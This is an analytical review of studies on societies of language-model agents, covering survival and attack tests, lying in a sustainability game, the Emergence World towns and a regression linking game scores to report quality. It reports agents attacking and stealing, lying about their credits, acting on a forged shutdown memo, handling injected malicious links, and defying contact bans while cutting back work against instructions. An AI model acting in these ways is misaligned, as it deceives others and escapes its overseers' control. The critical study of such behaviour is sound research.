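GovSim's agents can harm each other only by taking too much. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave agents more direct ways to compete in a world modelled on Sugarscape. Agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, lose 2 units of energy when they move and 1 when they stay put, and die when they run out. They can gather energy, give it to others, use 150 units to produce an offspring, or attack another agent, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no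 instruction to survive.

After running whole populations of some models, the researchers tested eight models using pairs of agents, which stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from behind a lethal poison zone. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked, shared energy or obeyed the instruction.

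| Model | Attacked | Attacked when the prompt mentioned a game | Shared | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

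The table doesn't support a single survival trait, though Masumori and Ikegami interpret the results as signs of survival-oriented behaviour that models acquire in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the trials but always obeyed the instruction to cross the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away but refused to cross in most trials. A test of one behaviour would have predicted the other poorly.

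The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six when the prompt mentioned a game. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution about small games in general, because a model that recognises a situation as a game may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

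In the earlier population runs, agents could gather, share, attack and reproduce for 1,000 steps, with reproduction capped at 60 agents. GPT-4o's agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents also attacked, mostly when they shared less. GPT-4.1 Mini's agents kept trying to reproduce, rarely shared and did not attack.

For these three models, the pair test would have predicted which populations contained violence. It would not have predicted sharing, since GPT-4o never shared in the pair test under the standard prompt. This is probably because the pairs had nothing to spare, while the populations could gather energy. A model's behaviour under extreme scarcity may show what it can do without showing what it usually does.

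### One model with many outcomes

Before attributing a difference between two societies to their models, it helps to know how much outcomes vary when the model stays the same. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* shows this well with a sustainability game in which every language-model agent runs on GPT-5-mini. The researchers changed only what the agents knew, what they could tell each other and the starting size of the shared resource.

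Twenty agents each own polluting industry, green industry and weapons, and each can see or attack only its neighbours on a network. A successful attacker takes industry from its victim, and an agent that loses all its industry is out of the game. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, and so do weapons that an agent's green industry doesn't offset. If the biosphere reaches zero within 40 steps, the society collapses and everybody loses. The prompt includes a deliberately false claim that green industry can restore the biosphere, when it can only slow the loss.

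In a first set of 96 runs, half of the populations could see how much their neighbours owned. Without this information, 39 of 48 runs ended in collapse, and on average 3.5 per cent of the biosphere remained. With it, there were nearly three times as many attacks, but 22.6 per cent of the biosphere remained and about twice as many populations reached the end with several agents still in the game.

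The researchers then kept this information available and let agents announce whom they planned to attack next:

| | Without announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in collapse | 40% | 7% |
| Biosphere remaining | 26% | 42% |
| Agents still in the game | 65% | 35% |
| Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |

Announcements protected the society as a whole but not its members. This is partly because an agent that has lost all its industry no longer pollutes through it. Each agent begins with 5 units of polluting industry and enough green industry to offset its weapons, so the population initially uses up 100 units of biosphere per step. If the agents had never built or attacked anything, they would have used up 4,000 units over 40 steps, leaving an average of about 48 per cent of the biosphere across the three starting levels used here (6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 units). Even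 with announcements, the populations did slightly worse than this on average.

Agents lied even when they hadn't been told they could. The researchers counted an announcement as false if the agent then attacked someone other than the announced target, attacked after promising peace, or didn't carry out an announced attack. This may overstate deception, because an agent can also change its plans when circumstances change. Telling agents they were allowed to lie mostly increased bluffing and diversion rather than attacks on neighbours they had promised to leave alone.

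Societies kept more of their biosphere when agents were allowed to lie. The share remaining rose from 40 to 46 per cent with permission, and from 54 to 61 per cent if agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been. No run collapsed when agents could see this record. An honesty test of GPT-5-mini could hardly have predicted that permission to deceive would go together with better outcomes for the group. Telling agents how much biosphere was left also made them deplete it more slowly and lie less often.

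Collapse rates within one model range from 7 to 40 per cent, a spread comparable to the differences between some of the models in GovSim. Two models that produce different societies under one set of communication rules therefore might not differ in the same way under another.

### Five towns

The most elaborate comparison comes from Emergence World, a simulated town in which agents run continuously for 15 days. Its developer, Emergence AI, is a US company that builds autonomous agents and systems for coordinating them in businesses, according to Verdict. The company has a commercial interest in one of the study's main conclusions, that testing individual models isn't enough to make a system of agents safe.

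*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) puts ten agents in each of five towns. The agents have different roles, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving around, writing, trading and voting. Some tools let them punch, steal and set fire to buildings, which the rules forbid. Agents can change the rules or remove an agent if at least 70 per cent of those voting agree. Each agent's energy runs down over time, and it must act to earn more. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or is voted out.

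Four towns each used one model, and the fifth used all four. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*, and count only successful attacks, thefts and arson. The Gini coefficients come from the paper and measure inequality in the survivors' digital credits.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors after 15 days | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.48 |
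| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (extinct in about four days) | none |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (extinct within seven days) | none |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 0.59 |

The four single-model towns cover every combination of low or high crime with survival or extinction, so crime didn't predict survival. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes per day, but Grok's was extinct by about the fourth day, while Gemini's kept all its agents. Punches don't kill in this simulation. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they didn't take the actions needed to keep up their energy, and a test of cooperation or aggression would not have revealed that weakness.

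Akkil and colleagues did not test their models in small games, but Affonso's experiment included one of them, Gemini 3 Flash. It cooperated in more than half of its moves in that experiment, yet its town had the most crime of those Akkil and colleagues simulated. One model is not enough to establish that the two measures are unrelated, but this case shows that a model with a fairly high cooperation rate can still produce a very disorderly society.

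The researchers ran each configuration several times and published one representative run. They report that the general character of each town was consistent across runs, but the exact numbers varied. Extinction in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns is therefore better supported than a crime total of 683. Readers would need the other runs' figures to calculate how much the totals vary.

The models also differed in capability. The paper describes them as matched on cost, but Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are their developers' cheaper variants, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 belongs to a larger class than Anthropic's small Haiku models. This difference may explain some of the Claude town's stability.

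### Inequality, deception and early signs

The difference in inequality between the Claude and Gemini towns is too small to interpret. With ten agents, a change in one agent's wealth can noticeably shift the Gini coefficient, as Akkil and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't compare the towns with agents that act at random, and exchange rules alone can make identical agents very unequal.

The mixed town's coefficient of 0.59 is harder to dismiss, although it describes only three survivors. The maximum for three agents is 0.67, and 0.59 means that one of them held at least about 88 per cent of the credits. Extreme inequality can evidently exist alongside generous transfers. The mixed town also had the most active economy, and its agents voluntarily gave away 4.4 credits per head per day, compared with 0.8 in the Claude town and 1.4 in the Gemini town.

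The Claude town had no crime, but it had the most confirmed deception. In a typical case, an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down unless others sent some, while the town's records showed that it still had credits. The researchers used a language model to flag possible lies and then checked them against the records. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town, 12 in the mixed town, 5 in the Gemini town, 4 in the Grok town and none in the GPT-5-mini town. They set aside another 11 in the Claude town because agents had declared them experiments.

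These totals are lower for towns that ended early partly because they had less time to accumulate cases. The Grok town had 4 cases in about four days, or about one per day, close to the Claude town's 1.2. Both figures are minimums, since a lie that left no trace in the records could not be confirmed. Still, a developer who tested only whether Claude's agents obeyed the rules against violence and theft would have missed their main form of misconduct.

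Akkil and colleagues argue that the towns' outcomes were largely visible within the first week, which makes early warning a realistic goal. This is true of the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns but not very useful, because both populations were dead by the end of that week. Crime in the Gemini town rose steadily for the whole period, so its first week predicted the second well. But unlike a forecast based on a small game, extrapolating from a society's own early behaviour requires starting the society first.

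### The same models in mixed company

The mixed town is this study's best test of whether a model's agents behave the same way among other models. If they do, they should break the rules about as often there as they do among copies of themselves.

| Model | Agents in mixed town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
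| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

In the mixed town, three of the four models behaved roughly as they had in their own towns, but Grok's agents broke the rules about a tenth as often as they had in theirs. If each model's agents had broken the rules at the same rate per action as in their own town, the mixed town would have had about 385 violations. That forecast is about 60 per cent higher than the total of 237 from the paper's breakdown by agent, almost entirely because of Grok and Gemini. The error could be smaller, because the company's post gives 352 crimes for the same town.

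Emergence AI emphasises that Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own town but turned to "intimidation and theft" in the mixed one. The company suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours. The effect reported in the paper is much smaller than it sounds, since the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, two of which were thefts.

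But the change is probably not just chance. If the ten agents in the Claude town were as active as these two, they took about 41,000 actions, and at the mixed town's rate they would have committed about 15 violations instead of none. The two agents may have learned bad norms, but they may also have been retaliating. An agent that steals only from those who steal from it would commit no crimes in a town where nobody starts stealing. Its disposition would then be the same in both towns, and only its circumstances would differ.

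The paper also claims that violations follow the model rather than the agent's role. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The third, Anchor, committed three and broke the rules in 0.6 per cent of its actions, compared with 7.8 per cent for Flora. Violation rates therefore differed more than tenfold between agents on the same model in the same town, which a single rate per model does not show.

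Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed restraint. The deaths of seven agents are a simpler explanation, because crime stopped rising when they died, according to the company's post. One of them was Mira, which was removed after casting the deciding vote against itself. Losing a major offender like Mira can make a town peaceful even if the survivors don't change.

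### A second round with newer models

Emergence AI later ran eight towns with newer models, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. Seven towns used one model each: GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used several models. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. This time the company ran each town only once. Its researchers warn that the results show what can happen but not how often.

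The clearest repeated result was in the Grok town, where all ten agents ran out of energy and the town was extinct on the fourth day, as in the first round. This round used a different version of Grok, so the repeated failure suggests a weakness that persisted between releases. The GPT-5-mini town also died out early in the first round, but the GPT-5.5 town apparently did not. Predictions based on the first round would have been right about Grok but wrong about GPT, which fits the large changes between releases that Affonso found in small games.

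Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers also sent agents messages with malicious links or instructions. Agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the threat and warned others, but some agents continued to interact with the material or saved it in memory as useful information. One agent tried to open a malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Testing whether a model could recognise such a message would have overestimated the towns' safety, much as asking models about the collective-risk dilemma failed to show how they would contribute.

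On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo claiming that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. No town checked the claim before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed an act to preserve its heritage. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, while the Claude town took two days.

The Claude town also had a problem that had not appeared in the first round. Its agents decided that their economy required contact with people outside the simulation, set up public channels and received replies from four people. They kept seeking contact despite four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers blocked all contact, the agents took a collective "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81 per cent fewer messages, although they had been instructed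 to keep working. This behaviour would have been hard to predict from a cooperation rate or from the peaceful first Claude town.

Agents again behaved differently when they lived with other models. Some that had committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts per day when living only with agents of the same model almost stopped. In the new mixed town, Grok's agents committed violent or illegal acts more often than any others, whereas in the first round Gemini's agents had committed them far more often than Grok's. The models, the mixture and the attacks had all changed between rounds, so we cannot tell which change reversed the order of Grok and Gemini.

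## Statistical prediction across many models

Comparisons of whole societies usually cover too few models to show whether behaviour in small games predicts the outcome. GovSim's main comparison had 13 models, and the first round of Emergence World had four. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) studied 41 models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They scored each model on six group games, had teams of copies of the same model analyse data and write reports, and tested whether the game scores predicted how good the reports were.

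### Games and reports

The 41 models are open-weight, have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and come from twelve families, such as Gemma, Granite, Llama and Qwen. In each game, two groups of five copies of a model usually played for five rounds, and the researchers ran this 50 times per model. The agents chose numbers from 0 to 10:

| Game | What the number means | What an agent earns | Best for everyone |
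|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort | Twice the lowest effort of all ten agents, minus its own effort | 10 |
| Common pool | Tokens taken from a pool of 100 | Tokens taken, plus a tenth of three times what remains | 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same | The same, but agents can pay 1 token to take 2 from a member of their group | 0 |
| Collective risk | Tokens contributed per round | Tokens kept, with a 50 per cent risk of losing them if the total misses a target | About 1 |
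| Team production | Units withdrawn from a shared pool to do the team's work | 20 if both teams produce enough, minus units withdrawn | 6 |
| Public goods | Tokens given to the agent's own group | Tokens kept, plus shares of a group pool and a global pool | 10 |

The team-production game is the hardest to interpret. An agent's quality is the number of units it withdraws divided by ten, so an agent that withdraws nothing does no work. A team's output is 1,000 times the product of its five members' qualities, times the fraction of the 200-unit pool that remains. Each team must produce at least 50. If every agent withdraws 5 units, each team produces about 23 and the project fails. If every agent withdraws 6, each team produces about 54, and withdrawing more wastes resources.

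A model's profile consists of six averages, one per game, so it can't show how the model responds to its opponent's moves. In Affonso's games, for example, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 41 models, cooperated 14 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22 per cent after its opponent defected.

For the reports, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to prepare the data, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write up the results. The four tasks concerned animal populations, faulty industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the right answers. GPT-5.4 Mini graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the analysis uses scales from 0 to 1 for these grades. The researchers sampled 3,473 combinations of model, task, budget and other settings, and ran 17,388 simulations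 in total.

All four teams drew on one budget of 50 cents to 10 dollars, which was meant to create the same tension as a shared resource. But the budget rarely mattered, since only two of the 41 models used more than 50 cents per run on average at the stated prices, and larger budgets didn't noticeably improve any of the three grades. The reports therefore mainly test how well copies of a model work together, and only weakly test restraint.

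### The regression

Kumar and colleagues used a regression with two levels. The lower level allows for noise in the game scores:

$$\bar{y}_{ig} \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_{ig},\ \mathrm{SE}_{ig}^2), \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{ig} = \frac{s_{ig}}{\sqrt{n_{ig}}}.$$

Here $\bar{y}_{ig}$ is the average score of model $i$ in game $g$ over $n_{ig}$ simulations, $s_{ig}$ is the standard deviation between simulations, and $\theta_{ig}$ is the disposition that the score is meant to measure. The regression assumes that dispositions follow a bell curve across models, so it pulls noisy scores towards the average.

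The correction is small. The noisiest score had a standard error of about a quarter of the standard deviation between models, so a model that scored two standard deviations above average would be corrected to about 1.9. The correction covers only chance differences between runs of the same prompt. A second wording of the prompts hardly changed how close play came to the best outcome on average, but individual models could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out.

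The upper level predicts the grade $y_{ik}$ of model $i$ under condition $k$:

$$y_{ik} = \alpha + \sum_{g=1}^{6} \beta_g\,\theta_{ig} + \sum_{h=1}^{5} \delta_h\,b_{ih} + \sum_{c} \gamma_c\,x_{kc} + \varepsilon_{ik}.$$

The first sum covers the model's six dispositions, the second covers five measures $b_{ih}$ of its ability and type, and the third covers the features $x_{kc}$ of the condition (task, budget, team size and so on). Each coefficient $\beta$, $\delta$ or $\gamma$ is the weight of one of these predictors. The constant $\alpha$ is the baseline grade, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the part of the grade that the regression does not explain. The researchers estimated both levels together.

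The table gives the six values of $\beta$ for each grade. Each value is the predicted change in the grade if a model's game score is one standard deviation higher and everything else stays the same. All the 95 per cent intervals exclude zero except the one marked with an asterisk.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in weakest link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
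| Extraction from common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Extraction from common pool with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution in collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawal in team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Contribution in public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Even if every number in it is right, the table doesn't show that cooperative models write better reports. In weakest link, public goods and the two common-pool games, it is clear which choices are more cooperative. Of the twelve coefficients for these games, four link cooperative play to better reports, seven link it to worse ones, and one is indistinguishable from zero. For example, models that gave more to their own group wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

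Withdrawal in the team-production game is the only score with the same sign for all three grades. The paper concludes that models that withdraw from joint processes perform worse, but this confuses two meanings of "withdraw". Agents in the game withdraw units to work, so a high score means too much effort, not too little. A straight line also fits this game badly, because the best score is in the middle.

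Part of the pattern may arise because some models don't distinguish between the games. Several small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose numbers close to 10 in the weakest-link, common-pool and collective-risk games. That is ideal in weakest link, as selfish as possible in the common pool and wasteful in collective risk. If these models do the same in team production, a high withdrawal score may mostly identify models that don't tell the games apart, and it would not be surprising if they also wrote poor reports.

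### What 41 models can support

A model's game scores are the same in all of its conditions, so running more conditions doesn't add information about how models with different scores compare. The regression uses 41 models to estimate eleven coefficients for traits that vary only between models (six for games and five for ability and type). Neither the printed equation nor the appendix's full list of coefficients includes a separate term for each model, so the regression treats each model's conditions, 85 on average, as nearly independent evidence. This is odd, because the paper's other regression, which explains behaviour in the games, does include such terms.

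Leaving them out makes the intervals too narrow. If $m$ is the number of conditions per model, and $\rho$ is the share of the unexplained variance that comes from lasting differences between models, the true variance of a coefficient is larger than the reported one by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With $m = 85$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 9.4, so the intervals should be about three times as wide. The intervals for all three weakest-link effort coefficients would then include zero. The interval for team-production withdrawal and accuracy would widen from [−0.028, −0.017] to about [−0.04, −0.006], and would include zero if $\rho$ were above about 0.2. The intervals for withdrawal's associations with quality and completeness would exclude zero at either value of $\rho$. The paper does not report $\rho$, so these figures only show how sensitive the results are to it.

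The models aren't fully independent either. Ten of the 41 belong to the Qwen3 family, and some entries are the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variance in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Linguists have the same problem with related languages. A common remedy, described in *Computational Typology* (2025), is to split each trait into a part shared by the whole family and a part specific to the language. Doing the same for language models would show whether game scores predict reports within families or only distinguish one developer's models from another's.

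The conditions were also spread unevenly across models. Six Granite 4 models accounted for about a quarter of the 3,473 conditions, while two Gemma 4 and two Qwen3.6 models, among the most capable in the study, together accounted for 43. The coefficients therefore mostly reflect the behavior of smaller and weaker models.

### Two games that measure almost the same thing

The two common-pool games have the largest coefficients for quality, +0.651 and −0.520. These are best read together, because the games are identical apart from the sanctions, and a model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other. For a model one standard deviation above average in both, the predicted change in report quality is 0.651 − 0.520, or about 0.13, which is 13 points on a 100-point scale. The first coefficient alone would imply an implausible 65-point improvement for a model one standard deviation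 greedier than average.

When two predictors are strongly correlated, a regression can estimate their combined effect much better than their separate ones. A correlation of $r$ between them multiplies the variance of each coefficient by $1/(1 - r^2)$, which is about 10 if $r$ is 0.95. A check by Kumar and colleagues is consistent with this. They refitted the regression in two stages, so that the grades could not influence the estimated dispositions. The coefficients for quality shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, while their sum rose only from 0.13 to 0.16.

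All 18 coefficients for the game scores kept their signs in this check, which the paper takes as reassurance, but one coefficient shrank by a third and another by half, and the share of the variation in quality that the regression explained fell from 53 to 41 per cent. This is probably because the joint regression has no separate term for each model. If a model's reports are better than its scores suggest, the regression can account for the difference only by shifting its estimates of the model's dispositions slightly, within their margin of error. The two-stage figures are therefore safer.

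Kumar and colleagues interpret the opposite signs as evidence that a model's response to possible punishment is what matters. This is reasonable, because a model's extraction with sanctions minus its extraction without them is a simple measure of that response. But the coefficients for accuracy and completeness are positive, which is the opposite of what their interpretation implies. Models that kept taking more despite the sanctions wrote more accurate and more complete reports.

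Scores in any set of games are likely to be correlated. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* measured models' traits in five games and found that two dimensions, competitiveness and trust in the opponent, accounted for 69 per cent of the differences between models. A study with six game scores may therefore contain only two or three independent pieces of information about each model.

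### Ability as a rival explanation

A capable model may do well in games because it understands the rules, and may write good reports because it can program. The two results would then be correlated even if the model's disposition did not affect its reports. This is a serious possibility because language models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that one general factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models tasks from human psychology, found a weaker main factor that accounted for 39 per cent of the variance but still had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

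Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and claim only a "predictive association". They control for model size, whether the model reasons step by step, and scores on three benchmarks that test instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. Most studies control for less. The game scores still predict the grades after these controls.

However, controls remove a rival explanation only to the extent that they measure it accurately. In this data, GPT-OSS-20B has an instruction-following score of 30, while Gemma 3 1B, about a twentieth of its size, has 55, so the score may be a poor measure of ability. Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.6 with both a game score and report quality, which are otherwise unrelated. The game score and report quality would then have a correlation of 0.36. Controlling for a perfect measure of ability would reduce this to zero, but controlling for a benchmark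 with a reliability of 0.7 would leave a correlation of about 0.14. With 3,473 conditions that the regression treats as independent, even that correlation would look like a solid finding.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) argue in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that a model's general capability matters little to a group's output. They placed ten copies of a model in a simulated organisation for 20 rounds. Each task required pieces of information that other agents held. Sending information cost nothing, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible output, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and output was only 0.16.

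With eight models, though, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95 per cent interval of about −0.61 to 0.78. The result is compatible with ability being either nearly irrelevant or the main cause.

The study's more useful contribution is a way of measuring cooperation and competence separately. In one condition, a program sent all the requests and the agents only decided whether to answer. In another, the program answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and to finish their tasks.

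| Model | Normal output | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash helped others readily but worked badly, while o3 could do the work but withheld information. A single score for either model would not have shown this. A finished task needs both a request and an answer, so it makes sense to multiply the two measurements. The product has a correlation of about 0.87 with normal output, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.98. That is much higher than the correlation for general capability, but the formula was chosen after the data were collected, so it needs testing on other models. The o3-mini agents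 answered 95 per cent of requests in the normal condition but performed much worse when a program made the requests, so automation may have changed their behaviour as well as isolating it.

Yadav and colleagues also report a Gini coefficient for completed tasks, one of the few results on inequality that cover many models. It falls almost steadily as output rises, from 0.44 for GPT-4.1 Mini to 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-4.1 Mini's ten agents completed only about 12 tasks in total. Assigning those tasks to agents at random would also give an expected coefficient of about 0.44, so chance alone could explain the result, without any appeal to the model's disposition.

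Kumar and colleagues' study has no comparable figure. Its outcomes are properties of a finished report, so it offers no evidence on whether game scores predict inequality or collapse in a simulated society.

### What sample size does to a correlation

Statisticians calculate the uncertainty of a correlation $r$ by converting it with Fisher's formula,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n - 3}$ for $n$ models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives the 95 per cent interval. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the intervals are:

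| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.89 to 0.99 |
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 41 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

A comparison of four societies can rule out very little, even if their ranking matches the small game fairly well. With forty-one models, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to conclude that the relationship is positive, but the game might explain anywhere from 5 per cent to half of the variation. Controlling for ten other characteristics of the models widens the confidence interval for the correlation to between about 0.18 and 0.73. If models in the same family were near-copies of each other, twelve families would provide little more evidence than twelve models.

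These intervals are valid only if the researchers chose the game and the outcome beforehand. Someone who tries six games and three outcomes can test 18 correlations. If no real correlations existed and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5 per cent test about 60 per cent of the time.

### A study that could decide the question

Kumar and colleagues fitted and assessed their regression on the same 41 models. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising agents, and tested their regression on combinations left out of the fitting. It explained 37 per cent of the variation in performance and picked the best way of organising the agents in 87 per cent of the left-out cases, so it was better at ranking options than at predicting their scores. However, some of its predictors,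 such as how many messages the agents sent, are measured during the runs themselves, so a developer would have to run a team of agents before forecasting how well it would do.

In a decisive study, researchers would develop forecasting methods on existing models, publish the methods and forecasts, and only then run societies of models not used to develop the methods. Some of these new models should come from developers that are also new to the study, because a method could otherwise succeed by relying on similarities between models from the same developer. About 100 models in total, including at least a few dozen new ones, would be a sensible aim for measuring the correlations.

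The outcomes should be the cooperation rate, the Gini coefficient after a fixed number of rounds, and collapse by a criterion set in advance, with a population of randomly acting agents for comparison. Each model needs many runs, because unreliable outcome estimates would weaken every correlation, even if the forecasts were good. If half of a model's societies collapse, the collapse rate estimated from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for 20 runs. If true collapse rates differ between models with a standard deviation of 25 points, the reliability of the estimates is only about 0.56 with five runs, but 0.83 with 20.

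The study should then compare four kinds of predictor, with the same computing budget for each:

- General ability, as a single score from several benchmarks.
- Average rates from small games, measured with several wordings and payoffs.
- Response rules, measured with scripted partners and at different stock levels and rounds, which the researchers would turn into forecasts by simulating a population that follows them.
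- Small-group trials, in which a few copies of the model share a resource for a short time.

Scripted partners are necessary because agents that follow different rules can behave identically when grouped with copies of themselves. In a group of copies that starts at 2 tokens, an agent that always contributes 2 looks the same as one that matches its partners' last contribution. The two would differ from the second round on if their partners always contributed 4, which is one of the scripted conditions that researchers can add to the collective-risk dilemma of Huynh and colleagues.

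Measuring a model's complete response rule takes a lot of work, but there may be a quicker method. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) showed 100 models the same recorded sequences of actions and calculated how likely each model was to take each action. The resulting profiles helped predict performance, and similarities between models remained after the researchers controlled for success rate and size. The study covered only single agents doing tasks, but researchers could apply the same method to recorded histories from a simulated fishery.

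Small-group trials are worth including because a model's performance alone is an imperfect predictor of its performance with others. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes, first alone and then paired with a copy of themselves, with each copy seeing only part of the maze. Models that did well alone often did worse in pairs. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, performance alone correlated positively with performance in pairs, but InternVL3.5 did well alone and cooperated poorly. A trial with four copies would catch such exceptions directly, but could miss problems that appear only in larger groups.

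More detailed predictors are not necessarily more accurate. Na and colleagues added features to profiles of human players one at a time, keeping a feature only if it improved predictions. Across 616 public goods games and two other types of game, the best single-feature profiles gave better predictions than using no features, but adding more features brought no clear benefit. A response rule requires estimating many more numbers than an average rate does, so its forecasts could be worse if each estimate is noisy.

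For each kind of predictor, the researchers would compare the forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ for new models with the actual outcomes $y_i$:

$$R^2_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{old}})^2}.$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the old models' average, $\bar{y}_{\text{old}}$. If forecasts of the cooperation rate typically miss by 15 points and that guess misses by 25, the score is 0.64. A method that does worse than the guess gets a negative score. Assessing an ordinary regression on the same models it was fitted to can never reveal this failure.

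Comparing predictors would be more informative than any single score. If average rates forecast no better than general ability, the correlations in existing data probably reflect ability. If response rules forecast better than average rates, the feedback between agents matters in practice as well as in theory. The ranking of predictors could also differ between outcomes, so a method that forecasts cooperation well would still need to be tested on collapse and inequality.

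## Experiments that change the agents or the rules

Even a strong correlation across a hundred models would not prove that dispositions cause the differences between societies, because cooperative models may also be better at arithmetic or come from the same developer. Researchers can settle this with experiments that change either the agents' behavior or the simulated world's rules while keeping the other fixed.

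Let $Y(d, w)$ be a population outcome when agents with disposition $d$ live in world $w$. The effect of changing the agents is $Y(d', w) - Y(d, w)$, and the effect of changing the rules is $Y(d, w') - Y(d, w)$. A complete experiment also puts the new agents under the new rules, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the two. Suppose a fishery survives in 10 per cent of runs at baseline, 20 per cent with more cooperative agents, 20 per cent with a voluntary catch limit, and 90 per cent with both. Testing each change alone would suggest that neither helps much, even though together they raise survival by 80 percentage points.

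### Training one member of a team

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changed the agents in the red-black game, in which two teams of five play a prisoner's dilemma against each other for ten rounds. In each round, each team's members speak in turn and then vote to play black (cooperate) or red (defect). Both teams gain 3 points if both play black and lose 3 if both play red. If only one plays red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The points are multiplied by three in one round, by five in another and by ten in a third.

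The researchers made cooperative agents, which they call seeds, by training Qwen3-14B, the lowest scorer of seven models in a preliminary comparison. They first had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write example answers for 10,000 simulated games. They prompted it to respond to teammates' arguments, appeal to everyone's welfare, stay cooperative after being exploited and always vote to cooperate. They removed answers that relied on retaliation and trained Qwen3-14B on the rest.

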